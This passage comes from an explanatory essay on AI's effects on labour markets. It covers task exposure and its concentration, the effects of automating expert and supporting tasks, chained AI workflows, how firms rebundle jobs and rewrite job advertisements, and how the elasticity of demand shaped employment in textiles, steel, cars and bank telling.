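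If no machine can do the last task, output without the worker is zero, so the worker's contribution is the whole of the second column, which keeps rising. Amodei's remark about the last tenth is therefore most persuasive for tasks that AI will not be able to do for a long time. For other tasks, a rise in pay may be temporary, and the worker could not tell from wages that it was about to end.

Pay could come under pressure even before the firm buys the last machine, because the employer may be increasingly able to manage without the worker even as the worker contributes more. Leduc and Liu (2023), in a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, argue that the threat of automation can hold wages down even if firms don't adopt the technology. In an essay for EIG, Gans says that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

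The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas compares two jobs in which automating one more task would cost a firm $10 million. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other human tasks remain, but saves the whole wage if the automated task was the last. Firms therefore have more reason to automate jobs with a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than jobs with many, such as management consulting, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter on Imas's essay adds that a job with many tasks may become one with few as AI improves, so its workers become increasingly valuable until firms suddenly stop needing them.

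Workers as a whole can do badly even if the jobs that survive pay well. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate near full automation, so average income per remaining job need not fall. If 100 jobs that pay $50,000 each are reduced to five at the same pay, average pay is unchanged but total pay falls by 95%.

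### Concentrated exposure and exposure spread across a job

Hampole and colleagues, whose study of AI between 2010 and 2023 found falling demand for exposed tasks, also examined what happens to the workers who do them. In their model, two statistics describe how AI changes a firm's demand for an occupation. One is the average exposure of its tasks, a weighted sum like an ordinary exposure score. The other is how far the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks:

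Concentration = w₁(e₁ − average)² + w₂(e₂ − average)² + … + wₙ(eₙ − average)²

If each of three equally weighted tasks has an exposure of 1/3, the average exposure is 1/3 and the concentration is 0. If one task has an exposure of 1 and the other two have an exposure of 0, the average is still 1/3, but the concentration is 2/9, or about 0.22.

Higher average exposure to AI usually lowers demand for an occupation because software replaces labour in its tasks. It could raise demand if the firm responded to the occupation's cheaper output by using far more of it. For a given average, demand is higher when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their time to the others. A customer service chatbot affects most of an agent's tasks, so the agent has little other work to move to.

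To measure both statistics, Hampole and colleagues needed to know what each firm used AI for. They searched the online résumés of employees who build AI applications for their firms, and extracted more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 job descriptions. One JPMorgan employee, for example, listed forecasting fraud in lending and assessing credit risk. They then used software to compare these uses with about 20,000 O*NET tasks, and kept the closest 5% of matches. A task's exposure at a firm is the share of the firm's AI applications that match it, scaled by how heavily the firm uses AI. The same occupation can therefore have different exposure at JPMorgan and Walmart, which is impossible with a score based only on the occupation's task list.

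Firms that adopt AI may grow faster or slower for other reasons. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used the universities each firm had hired from in 2005–2009 as an instrument for its AI adoption. Some of those universities later produced many AI specialists, which made adoption easier for firms that already recruited there. For example, the banks State Street and BNY Mellon do similar business, but State Street hired mostly from New England and BNY Mellon from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. The researchers also used the AI applications of all other firms to predict which tasks each firm would target.

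| One standard deviation more of | Estimated effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Average exposure | Occupation's share of the firm's employment falls by about 14.5% |
| Concentration of exposure | Occupation's share of the firm's employment rises by about 7.5% |
| AI adoption by the firm | Firm's employment growth is 6.8 percentage points higher |

An occupation one standard deviation higher in both average exposure and concentration would thus lose about 7% of its share, roughly half the loss that average exposure alone would suggest. The two tend to occur together, with a correlation of about 0.67, but not always. For example, sales managers and telemarketers have similar average exposure to AI for customer service, but sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

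Growth at firms that adopted AI offset much of the remaining loss. Within firms, employment in exposed occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid occupations. But exposed occupations were more common in firms that adopted AI and grew, so their share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation workers also lost share, despite little exposure, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

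These comparisons between firms and occupations can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. Adopters may have grown partly by taking business from their rivals.

The directions of the effects are better established than their sizes. Without the instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raises employment by only 1.3% to 1.9%. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in measuring concentration, which is plausible because many firms have only a few AI applications to measure it from. They got similar results, −14% and +8%, in the first version of the paper, which used a different instrument based on AI employees at the other firms from which each firm usually hires.

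A bigger concern is that the results may not apply to generative AI. The data end in 2023, cover only publicly traded firms and leave out AI that firms buy from outside. A general-purpose chatbot can help with many tasks in the same job, so its effects may be less concentrated than those of the fraud detectors and forecasting tools in this study. Workers would then have fewer tasks unaffected by AI to move to.

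The results also don't confirm the O-ring model's assumption that the qualities of tasks multiply. In the formula that Hampole and colleagues derive, concentration can raise demand for an occupation even if its tasks are substitutes for each other. The estimates are still good evidence that people benefit from moving their time between tasks.

### Expert and less expert tasks

Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the choice of which tasks to automate greatly affects workers, because the remaining tasks determine who can do the job. The O-ring example doesn't capture this, because automating any one of its three tasks has the same effect.

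They compare two occupations that both consisted largely of routine work about 40 years ago, when computers were beginning to spread.

| Occupation | What software took over | What remained | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | Complex reconciliation and problem-solving | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | Counting and stocking | −13% | +175% |

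Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, software took over the tasks that required training. Many more people could then do the job, and their competition pushed wages down.

The task model with one kind of worker leaves out this effect on the supply of workers. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of tasks matters too. When an occupation loses tasks, employers need less of its labour, and wages and employment both tend to fall. A change in the expertise required moves wages and employment in opposite directions. Both effects can happen at once, so wages may rise in an occupation that loses many simple tasks if the effect of the change in expertise is stronger.

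The two occupations are illustrations, not strong evidence by themselves. Online shopping increased demand for warehouse work, which probably explains part of the 175%. Average pay can also rise just because less expert workers leave. If one clerk earns $30,000 and another earns $50,000, the average goes from $40,000 to $50,000 when the first leaves, although nobody has had a pay rise.

Autor and Thompson have broader evidence from 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. The relationship with wages held whether the total number of tasks rose or fell. Specialised vocabulary is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is to learn, and a correlation can't prove that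 automation caused the wage changes. But the pattern across hundreds of occupations makes it unlikely that the two clerks are unusual cases.

How expert a task is depends on the job it belongs to. Proofreading is among the less expert tasks of a professor and the more expert tasks of an editorial assistant. Software that automates proofreading could therefore raise a professor's pay and lower an editorial assistant's. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing, where software removed the expertise and left the labour, with accounting, where it removed the supporting tasks and left the expertise. Exposure scores don't distinguish between automating a job's expert tasks and automating its supporting ones.

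The effect can also reverse within one occupation. As Amazon expanded, its software greatly reduced the expertise that warehouse jobs required. Its robots may now take over the simple physical tasks, which would leave fewer jobs overall but make the remaining ones more technical and better paid.

### Two jobs with the same exposure score

Imagine a lawyer and a customer service agent whose jobs each have three equally weighted tasks and an exposure score of one third. For the lawyer, AI does all the document review but cannot interview clients or plan strategy. For the agent, AI handles a third of the enquiries from start to finish, so it does a third of each task (identifying problems, finding answers and replying).

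| Explanation | Lawyer | Customer service agent |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring automation | Output per lawyer rises up to 2.25 times if AI reviews documents as well as the lawyer did | The firm answers 1.5 times as many enquiries per agent, with no focus effect |
| Average and concentration of exposure | High concentration offsets part of the loss | Concentration is zero, so nothing offsets the loss within the firm |
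| Expertise | Pay rises and fewer people qualify | Pay rises if AI takes the easy enquiries and falls if it takes the hard ones |

The agent gets no focus effect because a good answer to one customer doesn't make the next answer more valuable. If the number of enquiries stays the same, the firm needs a third fewer agents, as a simple reading of the score would suggest.

Both explanations give the lawyer better prospects of higher pay when AI takes over document review, but they would disagree if it took over strategy instead. In the O-ring model, the lawyer's output would rise just as much, since the three tasks count equally and all workers are alike. In Autor and Thompson's account, lawyers were scarce because of the need to plan strategy. With that task automated, more people could do the job, and pay could fall even though each of them produced more. Autor and Thompson's prediction about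 wages is more convincing wherever newcomers can enter the occupation, because higher output raises pay only while workers are hard to replace.

### Whether exposure scores overstate displacement

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements", because the scores add tasks together, whereas the O-ring model multiplies their qualities. Hampole and colleagues' estimates give this some support, since a forecast based only on average exposure would miss the offsetting effect of exposure being concentrated in a few tasks. But the conclusion depends on tasks being complements, and even then it does not always hold.

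Exposure scores may not overstate automation's effect on a job if a firm can easily separate the job's tasks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* contrasts accountants, who apply tax law to particular clients, sign audits and carry the legal risk, with bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions and reconcile ledgers. The clerks' work is easier to split off and give to software. The US government projects that employment will grow by 5% for accountants and fall by 6% for the clerks in the decade to 2034. These projections are consistent with this explanation, but they have not yet been tested against actual employment.

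If tasks are substitutes, an exposure score can understate how much work AI displaces. Suppose customer service agents spend half their time on phone calls and half on written chat, and AI takes over the chat. The score is 0.5. If 40% of callers then switch to chat because it is faster, the agents keep only 30% of their original work.

Complementary tasks reduce displacement only if extra time on the remaining tasks produces something customers value. Running a payroll requires both correct calculations and correct payments, so the tasks are complements. But once the payments are correct, spending twice as long on them adds nothing. If the calculations took half the time and software now does them, the same payroll takes half as many hours, so a simple exposure score would have been about right.

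Even strong complementarity between tasks can't protect a job once a machine can do the last one. In the three-task example, a score of two thirds could accompany a threefold rise in output or come just before the firm stops employing anyone. The score overstates the risk to workers at the first stage and understates it at the second.

These comparisons also assume that the remaining tasks stay in the same job. Gans, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that firms may regroup the tasks that remain after automation, so that a skill that had no effect on the old wage becomes the main source of the new one. The work that would have filled the lawyer's freed hours might then go to a different worker.

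## How firms redraw jobs and workflows around AI

A firm that adopts AI can reorganise work at several levels. An insurer, for example, can change the workflow by having software check each claim before a clerk reads it instead of afterwards. It can change which tasks make up a job by giving the same clerk both claims and complaints. It can also change the organisation by hiring fewer clerks and more fraud investigators, or by using AI in departments that never had it. None of these changes would alter the clerks' exposure score.

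### Chains of AI steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of tasks, or steps, all of which the firm must complete. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings.

The data scientist can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also run several neighbouring steps in a row while the data scientist checks only the last result, which the paper calls a chain. For example, the data scientist might ask for a draft report, leave AI to find the data and run the analysis along the way, and check only the draft. If the draft is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again, so on average:

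Human time for a chain = time to prompt AI and check the last step ÷ probability that AI gets every step right

Suppose a process has five steps that each take a person ten minutes. AI can do three of them without mistakes, and each chain of consecutive AI steps needs six minutes of human checking.

| Arrangement | Steps done by hand | Checking | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 × 10 minutes | None | 50 minutes |
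| AI does steps 1, 3 and 5 | 2 × 10 minutes | 3 × 6 minutes | 38 minutes |
| AI does steps 2, 3 and 4 | 2 × 10 minutes | 1 × 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

Exposure is 60% whether the three steps are scattered or consecutive, but AI saves twice as much time when they are consecutive. If AI gets each step right only 90% of the time, the work takes 40 minutes with the steps scattered and about 28 minutes with them consecutive.

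Sometimes the order of steps determines whether a firm uses AI at all. One of the paper's examples, with the times read as minutes, has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes eight minutes by hand. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time, and each attempt takes six minutes to check, so using AI for that step alone takes 8.6 minutes on average. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does everything by hand. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can run them as a chain, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes instead of 16 by hand.

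The model's most doubtful assumption is that checking a chain takes the same time however many steps it contains. Demirer and colleagues point out that chains still save time even if each added step needs a little extra checking. In the five-step example, three extra minutes for each added step would raise the adjoining total from 26 to 32 minutes. But a well-written report can hide a mistake in the data, and a worker who has to redo the analysis to find it saves no time. The model also assumes that the worker always notices when a chain has failed.

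### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Another of the paper's examples shows that firms won't always give each task in a chain to whoever does it more cheaply, although economists usually expect them to.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Average minutes with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
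| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three in a chain takes only 15.6 minutes, because the worker doesn't have to check the first step separately. AI does the middle step because it falls between a step that is slow to check and one that is quick to check. If a person did the middle step, they would have to check the first one before starting.

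None of these steps meets the 50% time-saving threshold of *GPTs are GPTs* on its own, so a rater who judged them separately would score the job's exposure as zero. But the chain takes 60% less time than the 39 minutes needed by hand. The numbers are invented, and this chain succeeds in only about one attempt in four, so the saving depends on a worker who can recognise failure in four minutes. Still, the example shows that a process can score high even when every task in it scores low.

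As in the O-ring model, a firm may reorganise suddenly while AI improves gradually. In a two-step version of the example, the firm uses no AI until the success rate on the easier step reaches 50%. It then uses AI for that step alone until the rate reaches about 92%, and for both steps after that. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) gives a different reason for a slow start. Doing one task can make a worker better at related ones, so people may keep doing some tasks that AI could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little to output, while automating the rest adds more.

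### Whether AI use follows the workflow

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two sets of workflows. The first treats each of 872 O*NET occupations as a workflow. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5-mini, arrange them. The second contains 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement and order management, whose order practitioners had recorded. The researchers measured exposure with the human labels in *GPTs are GPTs*, counting both E1 and E2 as exposed. They measured actual AI use with Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude.

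| Measure | O*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run of steps done with AI | 1.45 steps | 1.16 steps |
| Rise in the probability of AI use when a neighbouring step is done with AI | 4 to 6 percentage points | Not tested |
| Change in the share of steps done with AI when exposed steps are more scattered by one standard deviation | −0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero | −0.26 to −0.35 standard deviations |

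The runs are short, but in both sets they are longer than in 1,000 random rearrangements of the same data.

To test whether neighbouring steps matter, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 tasks. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighbouring step was too. The difference fell to 4 to 6 points when they allowed for differences between either groups of occupations or kinds of activity. AI use two steps away made almost no difference. For comparison, people used AI for about 13% of all O*NET tasks.

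The link between neighbouring tasks was weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of tasks within each occupation. Some occupations may have more people who like using AI, which would raise its use in all their tasks, but the shuffling test shows that this cannot explain the whole result. However, the records pool conversations from many people, so two neighbouring tasks can both count as done with AI even if nobody ever ran them as a chain. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a task's position in the workflow matters than that chaining is the reason.

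The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear effect for occupations, but it measured scatter across E1 and E2 tasks while controlling only for the share of E1 tasks, so its measure partly captured how many E2 tasks an occupation had. The current version controls for the shares of both, and the effect for occupations is no longer detectable. The effect for business processes remains, which the researchers suggest may be because practitioners recorded the true order of steps. However, these processes cover a narrower range of work, and their labels are rougher because the researchers had to borrow them from the most similar O*NET tasks.

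### Hand-offs and the boundaries of jobs

Given more time, a firm can also change which tasks it gives to each worker. In the long-run version of the model, a worker who can do more kinds of task earns a higher wage, even while doing something simple. Splitting the job between workers avoids paying that higher wage for simple tasks, but it adds a hand-off, in which one worker explains to the next what they have done and why. A university, for example, pays a professor's rate for wiping the board because calling in a lower-paid worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

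Cost of a job = hourly pay for all the skills it needs × (time on its tasks + hand-off time)

Suppose a product needs task A and then task B. Each takes an hour and requires a skill worth $20 an hour, so someone with both skills earns $40 an hour. If two people share the work, the one who does A also spends time handing it over.

| Situation | Two jobs | One job |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-off takes three hours | $100 | $80 |
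| AI writes the notes for the next worker, and the hand-off takes half an hour | $50 | $80 |
| AI also does B, leaving six minutes of checking that requires a skill worth $5 an hour | $30.50 | $27.50 |

The firm starts with one broad job, splits it when AI makes hand-offs easy, and merges it again when AI takes over most of B. In the last row, the firm no longer needs the worker who did B, even though a person still has to check B. Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether AI will broaden or narrow jobs, because it lowers the cost of both arrangements. That seems right, given how easily the answer changes in this example.

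### The radiologist's remaining tasks

In an essay for EIG, Gans describes two ways a hospital could reorganise radiology jobs around AI. In his example, before AI, a radiologist reads images and advises other doctors, while a technical worker handles quality assurance and oversees the hospital's models. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could create a broad clinical job that combines advising doctors with overseeing the model, or it could have a senior clinician concentrate on advice and a specialist monitor the model.

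Gans models the trade-off behind such choices, ranking tasks by the expertise they need. In the model, a job's wage depends on the task that needs the most expertise. A firm that adds simpler tasks to the job pays that wage for them too, but if it gives them to someone else, that person must reconstruct what the first worker already knows.

Suppose the hospital needs 20 hours of advice a week, at $200 an hour, and 20 hours of model oversight, which a specialist would do for $80 an hour. One broad job covering both costs 40 × $200, or $8,000. Splitting the work costs $4,000 + $1,600, or $5,600, plus the specialist's pay for time spent learning about the cases. The broad job is cheaper only if that learning takes more than 30 hours a week.

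Under either choice, someone can lose a job or a large part of their pay. If the hospital creates the broad job, the technical worker may have to leave, even though AI has taken over none of that worker's tasks. If it splits the work, a radiologist who reads images well but advises poorly has little left to offer. An exposure score for radiologists would be the same in both cases. Studies that assume fixed jobs can therefore be wrong in either direction, as Gans notes.

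The design of the AI system affects whether automation is more likely to split a job or widen it. In Gans's model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, presumably because another worker can then take over without knowing the case. When operating the machine requires knowledge of the case, automation can widen the job of the worker who knows it, at least for jobs below the most expert one. AI can also change job boundaries without automating anything, by making this knowledge easier to pass on.

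In the model, rules that keep a job's tasks together can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. A professional body that defends its members' existing duties could therefore save their jobs but cause their assistants to lose theirs.

### Signs of new combinations of tasks

Freelance projects offer an early view of how tasks are regrouped, since a client can ask for a new combination without creating a permanent job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares AI-related posts on Upwork with other posts. A post counts as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. These posts request slightly more tasks than others. They also combine tasks that clients seldom requested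 together before generative AI, even when compared with posts of similar breadth.

Fixed budgets in AI-related posts are about 52% higher than in other posts from the same category and month. A larger budget may pay for more work, and clients who ask for AI may be more ambitious or have more money, so the gap does not mean that using AI raises a freelancer's pay by half. Posts also state what clients offer, which may differ from what they pay. Both companies have a commercial interest in finding that AI creates work for people. However, the report also documents losses, with content-writing posts falling at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

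Workers also appear to be using AI for tasks outside their usual occupations. Chin and colleagues cite OpenAI research on work-related ChatGPT messages that could be linked to a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5% of these messages, the task traditionally belonged to an occupation other than the user's. This shows what people attempt with AI, which may differ from what their employers would trust them to do.

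Advertisements for permanent jobs are harder to interpret. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, reports that they increasingly combine technical work with coordination, documentation and compliance. But according to the study, this is not evidence of job redesign, because employers often copy such phrases from one advertisement to the next.

### Who gains and loses within an occupation

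Even if a firm doesn't move tasks between jobs, a job can change enough to make some of its workers richer and others poorer. After power looms arrived, for example, many people still worked as weavers, but they spent more of their time fixing faults and coordinating several looms. Freund and Mann (2025) call this job transformation and project its effects for large language models in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*.

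In their model, each occupation requires a set of tasks, and each worker is better at some of them than at others. When a machine takes over a task, workers spend proportionately more time on the rest. Workers can also change occupation. In a simplified example, an office job is half document processing and half client contact, and it pays the average of what the worker's two skills are worth per hour.

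| Worker | Document skill | Client skill | Pay before AI | Pay after AI processes the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist | $40 | $20 | $30 | $25, after leaving for another job |
| Client specialist | $20 | $40 | $30 | $40 |
| Newcomer | $10 | $44 | $30, in another job | $44 |

Average pay in the occupation rises from $30 to $42 an hour, but one of its two original workers loses $5. The newcomer, who gains most, had been kept out of the job by poor document skills until AI removed that barrier.

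To estimate such effects in the United States, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They inferred people's skills from the occupations and wages recorded in a long-running American survey that began in 1979. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for example, their wage as an engineer helps show how well they code, and their wage as an economist helps show how well they write. They used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* to identify the tasks that language models could automate.

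The most exposed tasks involve processing information, which is common in office and administrative work. Freund and Mann project that workers who chose these jobs because they excel at such tasks will leave and lose pay, while those who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating work will stay and gain. They project the largest gains for people who move into these occupations. Average pay in the most exposed occupations would rise, but largely because different people would hold the jobs.

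People differ more in their skill at tasks exposed to language models than at tasks exposed to industrial robots. Occupational averages therefore predict the effects on individual workers less well for language models than they did for robots.

These projections may overstate the gains, because the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers can enter without pushing prices down. If many more people can do a job, the client specialist may gain much less than $10 an hour. The result that workers in one occupation will fare differently is more reliable, since it requires only that their skills differ and that AI affects some tasks more than others.

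### How employers rewrite job advertisements

Employers can reduce their demand for exposed work by hiring for different jobs or by changing what the same jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated the two using US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled about 9.4 million from more than 188 million, used a language model to extract the tasks in each, and classified whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time each task takes. Each advertisement has its own exposure score, so scores can change between advertisements with the same job title.

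They then split the change in average exposure into three parts. Suppose half of a firm's advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for salespeople, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, only 40% are for analysts, and the analysts' exposure has fallen to 0.7 because the firm has rewritten the job. The average is now 0.4.

- Hiring for different jobs: moving a tenth of the advertisements from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the average by 0.06.
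- Redesigning jobs: lowering the exposure of half the advertisements by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.05.
- Interaction: the redesigned job now makes up a smaller share of advertisements, which adds back 0.01.

From the third quarter of 2023, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure across the economy, job redesign for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the other 8.5%. Senior jobs adjusted earlier, and hiring for different jobs made up 70.8% of their change. Junior jobs changed through a broader mix of all three, so people starting their careers may find both different jobs on offer and different tasks within those jobs.

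It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Average exposure rose until early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, then fell through 2023 and later partly recovered. Other causes, such as the general state of hiring, therefore probably contributed to the fall. The contribution from redesign turned negative only around the third quarter of 2023, which fits better with the spread of AI tools in companies.

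A job advertisement also does not show why the employer no longer lists a task. Software or another worker may now do it, or the employer may take it for granted because any applicant with a chatbot can do it. All three would count as redesign, but only the switch to software would be displacement.

Redesign may harm workers more when it removes the expert part of a job. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. The study found that automation predicts stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowers the expertise a job requires. The wage result agrees with Autor and Thompson's account of expert tasks, but the job losses fit that account only if losing tasks reduces employment more than the entry of new workers raises it.

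### When reorganisation increases displacement

Firms that redesign their work also tend to differ in other ways, so experiments could show how much reorganisation itself matters. In one by Kim and co-authors (2026), start-ups had the same AI tools and training, and the only difference was what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. Demirer and colleagues cite it as evidence that technology raises productivity mainly when firms change their organisation too. Start-ups have few established jobs and routines to change, so older firms might gain less from the same lesson or take longer to apply it.

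Higher productivity from reorganisation can mean fewer jobs. If 100 people work on the five-step process described earlier and output stays the same, the firm needs 76 of them when the AI-capable steps are scattered, but only 52 when those steps are next to each other. Rearranging the process would therefore double the number of jobs cut, from 24 to 48, with no change in AI's abilities or in the exposure score. The chaining model takes the order of steps as given, and some orders cannot change. For example, a bank cannot assess a loan application before it arrives. But many routines exist only because of how people used to share the work, and firms have a strong incentive to rearrange those.

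Reorganising work can improve a job while reducing the number of people who hold it. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) includes a scenario for 2035, attributed to Beger, in which AI handles routine scans before they reach the radiologist. The radiologist concentrates on ambiguous and high-stakes cases, takes responsibility for AI-processed reports, and spends more time with patients and other doctors. Each radiologist produces more, so departments employ fewer. Regulation and payment rules slow the change but do not reverse it. This is a scenario, not a forecast from data. The fall in employment depends on the number of scans growing more slowly than the number each radiologist can handle.

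## When cheaper output leads to more jobs

In some industries, unlike radiology in that scenario, output has grown faster than productivity, and employment has risen. Much of the difference comes from the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%.

### The condition for one industry

Suppose that labour is an industry's only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost of production:

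Price = wage ÷ output per worker

If output per worker rises by a factor g and the wage stays the same, the price falls to 1/g of its old level. With a constant elasticity of demand, e, customers then buy gᵉ times as much. Each unit takes only 1/g as much labour, so:

New employment ÷ old employment = gᵉ ÷ g = g^(e−1)

The table shows what happens when output per worker doubles, so that g is 2 and the price halves.

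| Elasticity of demand | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Employment rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. In this example, all customer spending goes to workers, so employment rises if and only if total spending on the product rises. People often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed.

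### When the assumptions fail

Most industries have costs other than labour. If labour is half the cost of a product and the other half doesn't change, doubling output per worker lowers the price by only 25%. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, output then rises by 54% and employment falls by 23%, whereas employment would rise by 41% if labour were the only cost. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment from falling.

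The result is the same if labour is the only cost but firms keep half the saving as profit, because the price again falls by only 25%. Hampole and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI grew, but those firms may have taken customers from rivals, so their growth doesn't show that demand for their industries' products was elastic.

Changes in quality also affect demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises output by only 41%, but employment would hold steady if the product also improved enough for customers to want another 41% on top of that. A worse product reduces demand. Customers may use a support line less if a poor chatbot answers it, even if each call costs very little.

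The formula also assumes that each unit of output still needs some human labour. If machines do all the work, no amount of sales growth will create jobs. Besides elastic demand, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore requires that technology be a poor substitute for the people in the occupation.

In the past, automation has usually left some of an occupation's tasks to people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Some had disappeared because demand for the service declined, as with boarding-house keepers, or because the technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation. This history is weak evidence about AI systems that may eventually do every task in an occupation.

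### Textiles, steel and cars

The elasticity of demand for an industry's product can change as the product gets cheaper. In the American textile, steel and car industries, employment grew for decades while productivity rose rapidly, and then fell while productivity kept rising.

In cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If the share of demand met by imports stayed the same, the labour needed to make the cloth roughly tripled. Later productivity gains did not raise demand enough to offset the labour they saved. Mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In primary steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline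 since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value them differently. Someone might pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, people buy it for only a few uses, and a price cut leads them to buy it for many more. Once the price is low, people already have cloth for nearly everything they want, so further cuts add little demand.

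Suppose people's uses for a yard of cloth are worth between $0 and $100, spread evenly across that range, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Labour is the only cost and the wage is constant, so the labour in each yard falls in proportion to the price.

| Price per yard | Share of possible uses for which people buy cloth | Elasticity of demand | Employment, where $80 cloth = 100 |
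|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20% | 4 | 100 |
| $50 | 50% | 1 | 156 |
| $20 | 80% | 0.25 | 100 |

With tastes unchanged throughout, employment rises by more than half as the price falls from $80 to $50. By the time the price reaches $20, employment is back where it started, although people buy four times as much cloth. Bessen shows that several other common distributions of the values also make demand elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones.

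Bessen estimated the elasticities at the beginning and end of each industry's records.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates "very rough". The model accounts for at least 98% of the variation in demand per person, but many models would fit closely because prices and incomes followed long trends. The timing is more persuasive. Consumption rose rapidly after particular inventions: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Rising incomes are the main rival explanation, but prices fell by much more than incomes rose. Between 1810 and 2011, US income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

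If demand is elastic, faster technical progress creates jobs faster, but it also saturates demand sooner. Textile employment took more than a century to peak. If AI cut an industry's costs much more quickly, employment there could go through the same rise and fall in far less time. This is partly why Bessen limited the analysis to the next ten or twenty years.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

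American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of tellers' most common tasks, dispensing cash and accepting deposits. A transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026).

Many economists use bank tellers as an example of a job that survived automation. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more of their time building relationships with customers and selling them other services, so the tasks that ATMs couldn't do became more valuable.

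These figures suggest that new branches made up for most of the lost urban jobs. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. Without the new branches, the loss would have been 35%. Nationally, the number of tellers still grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

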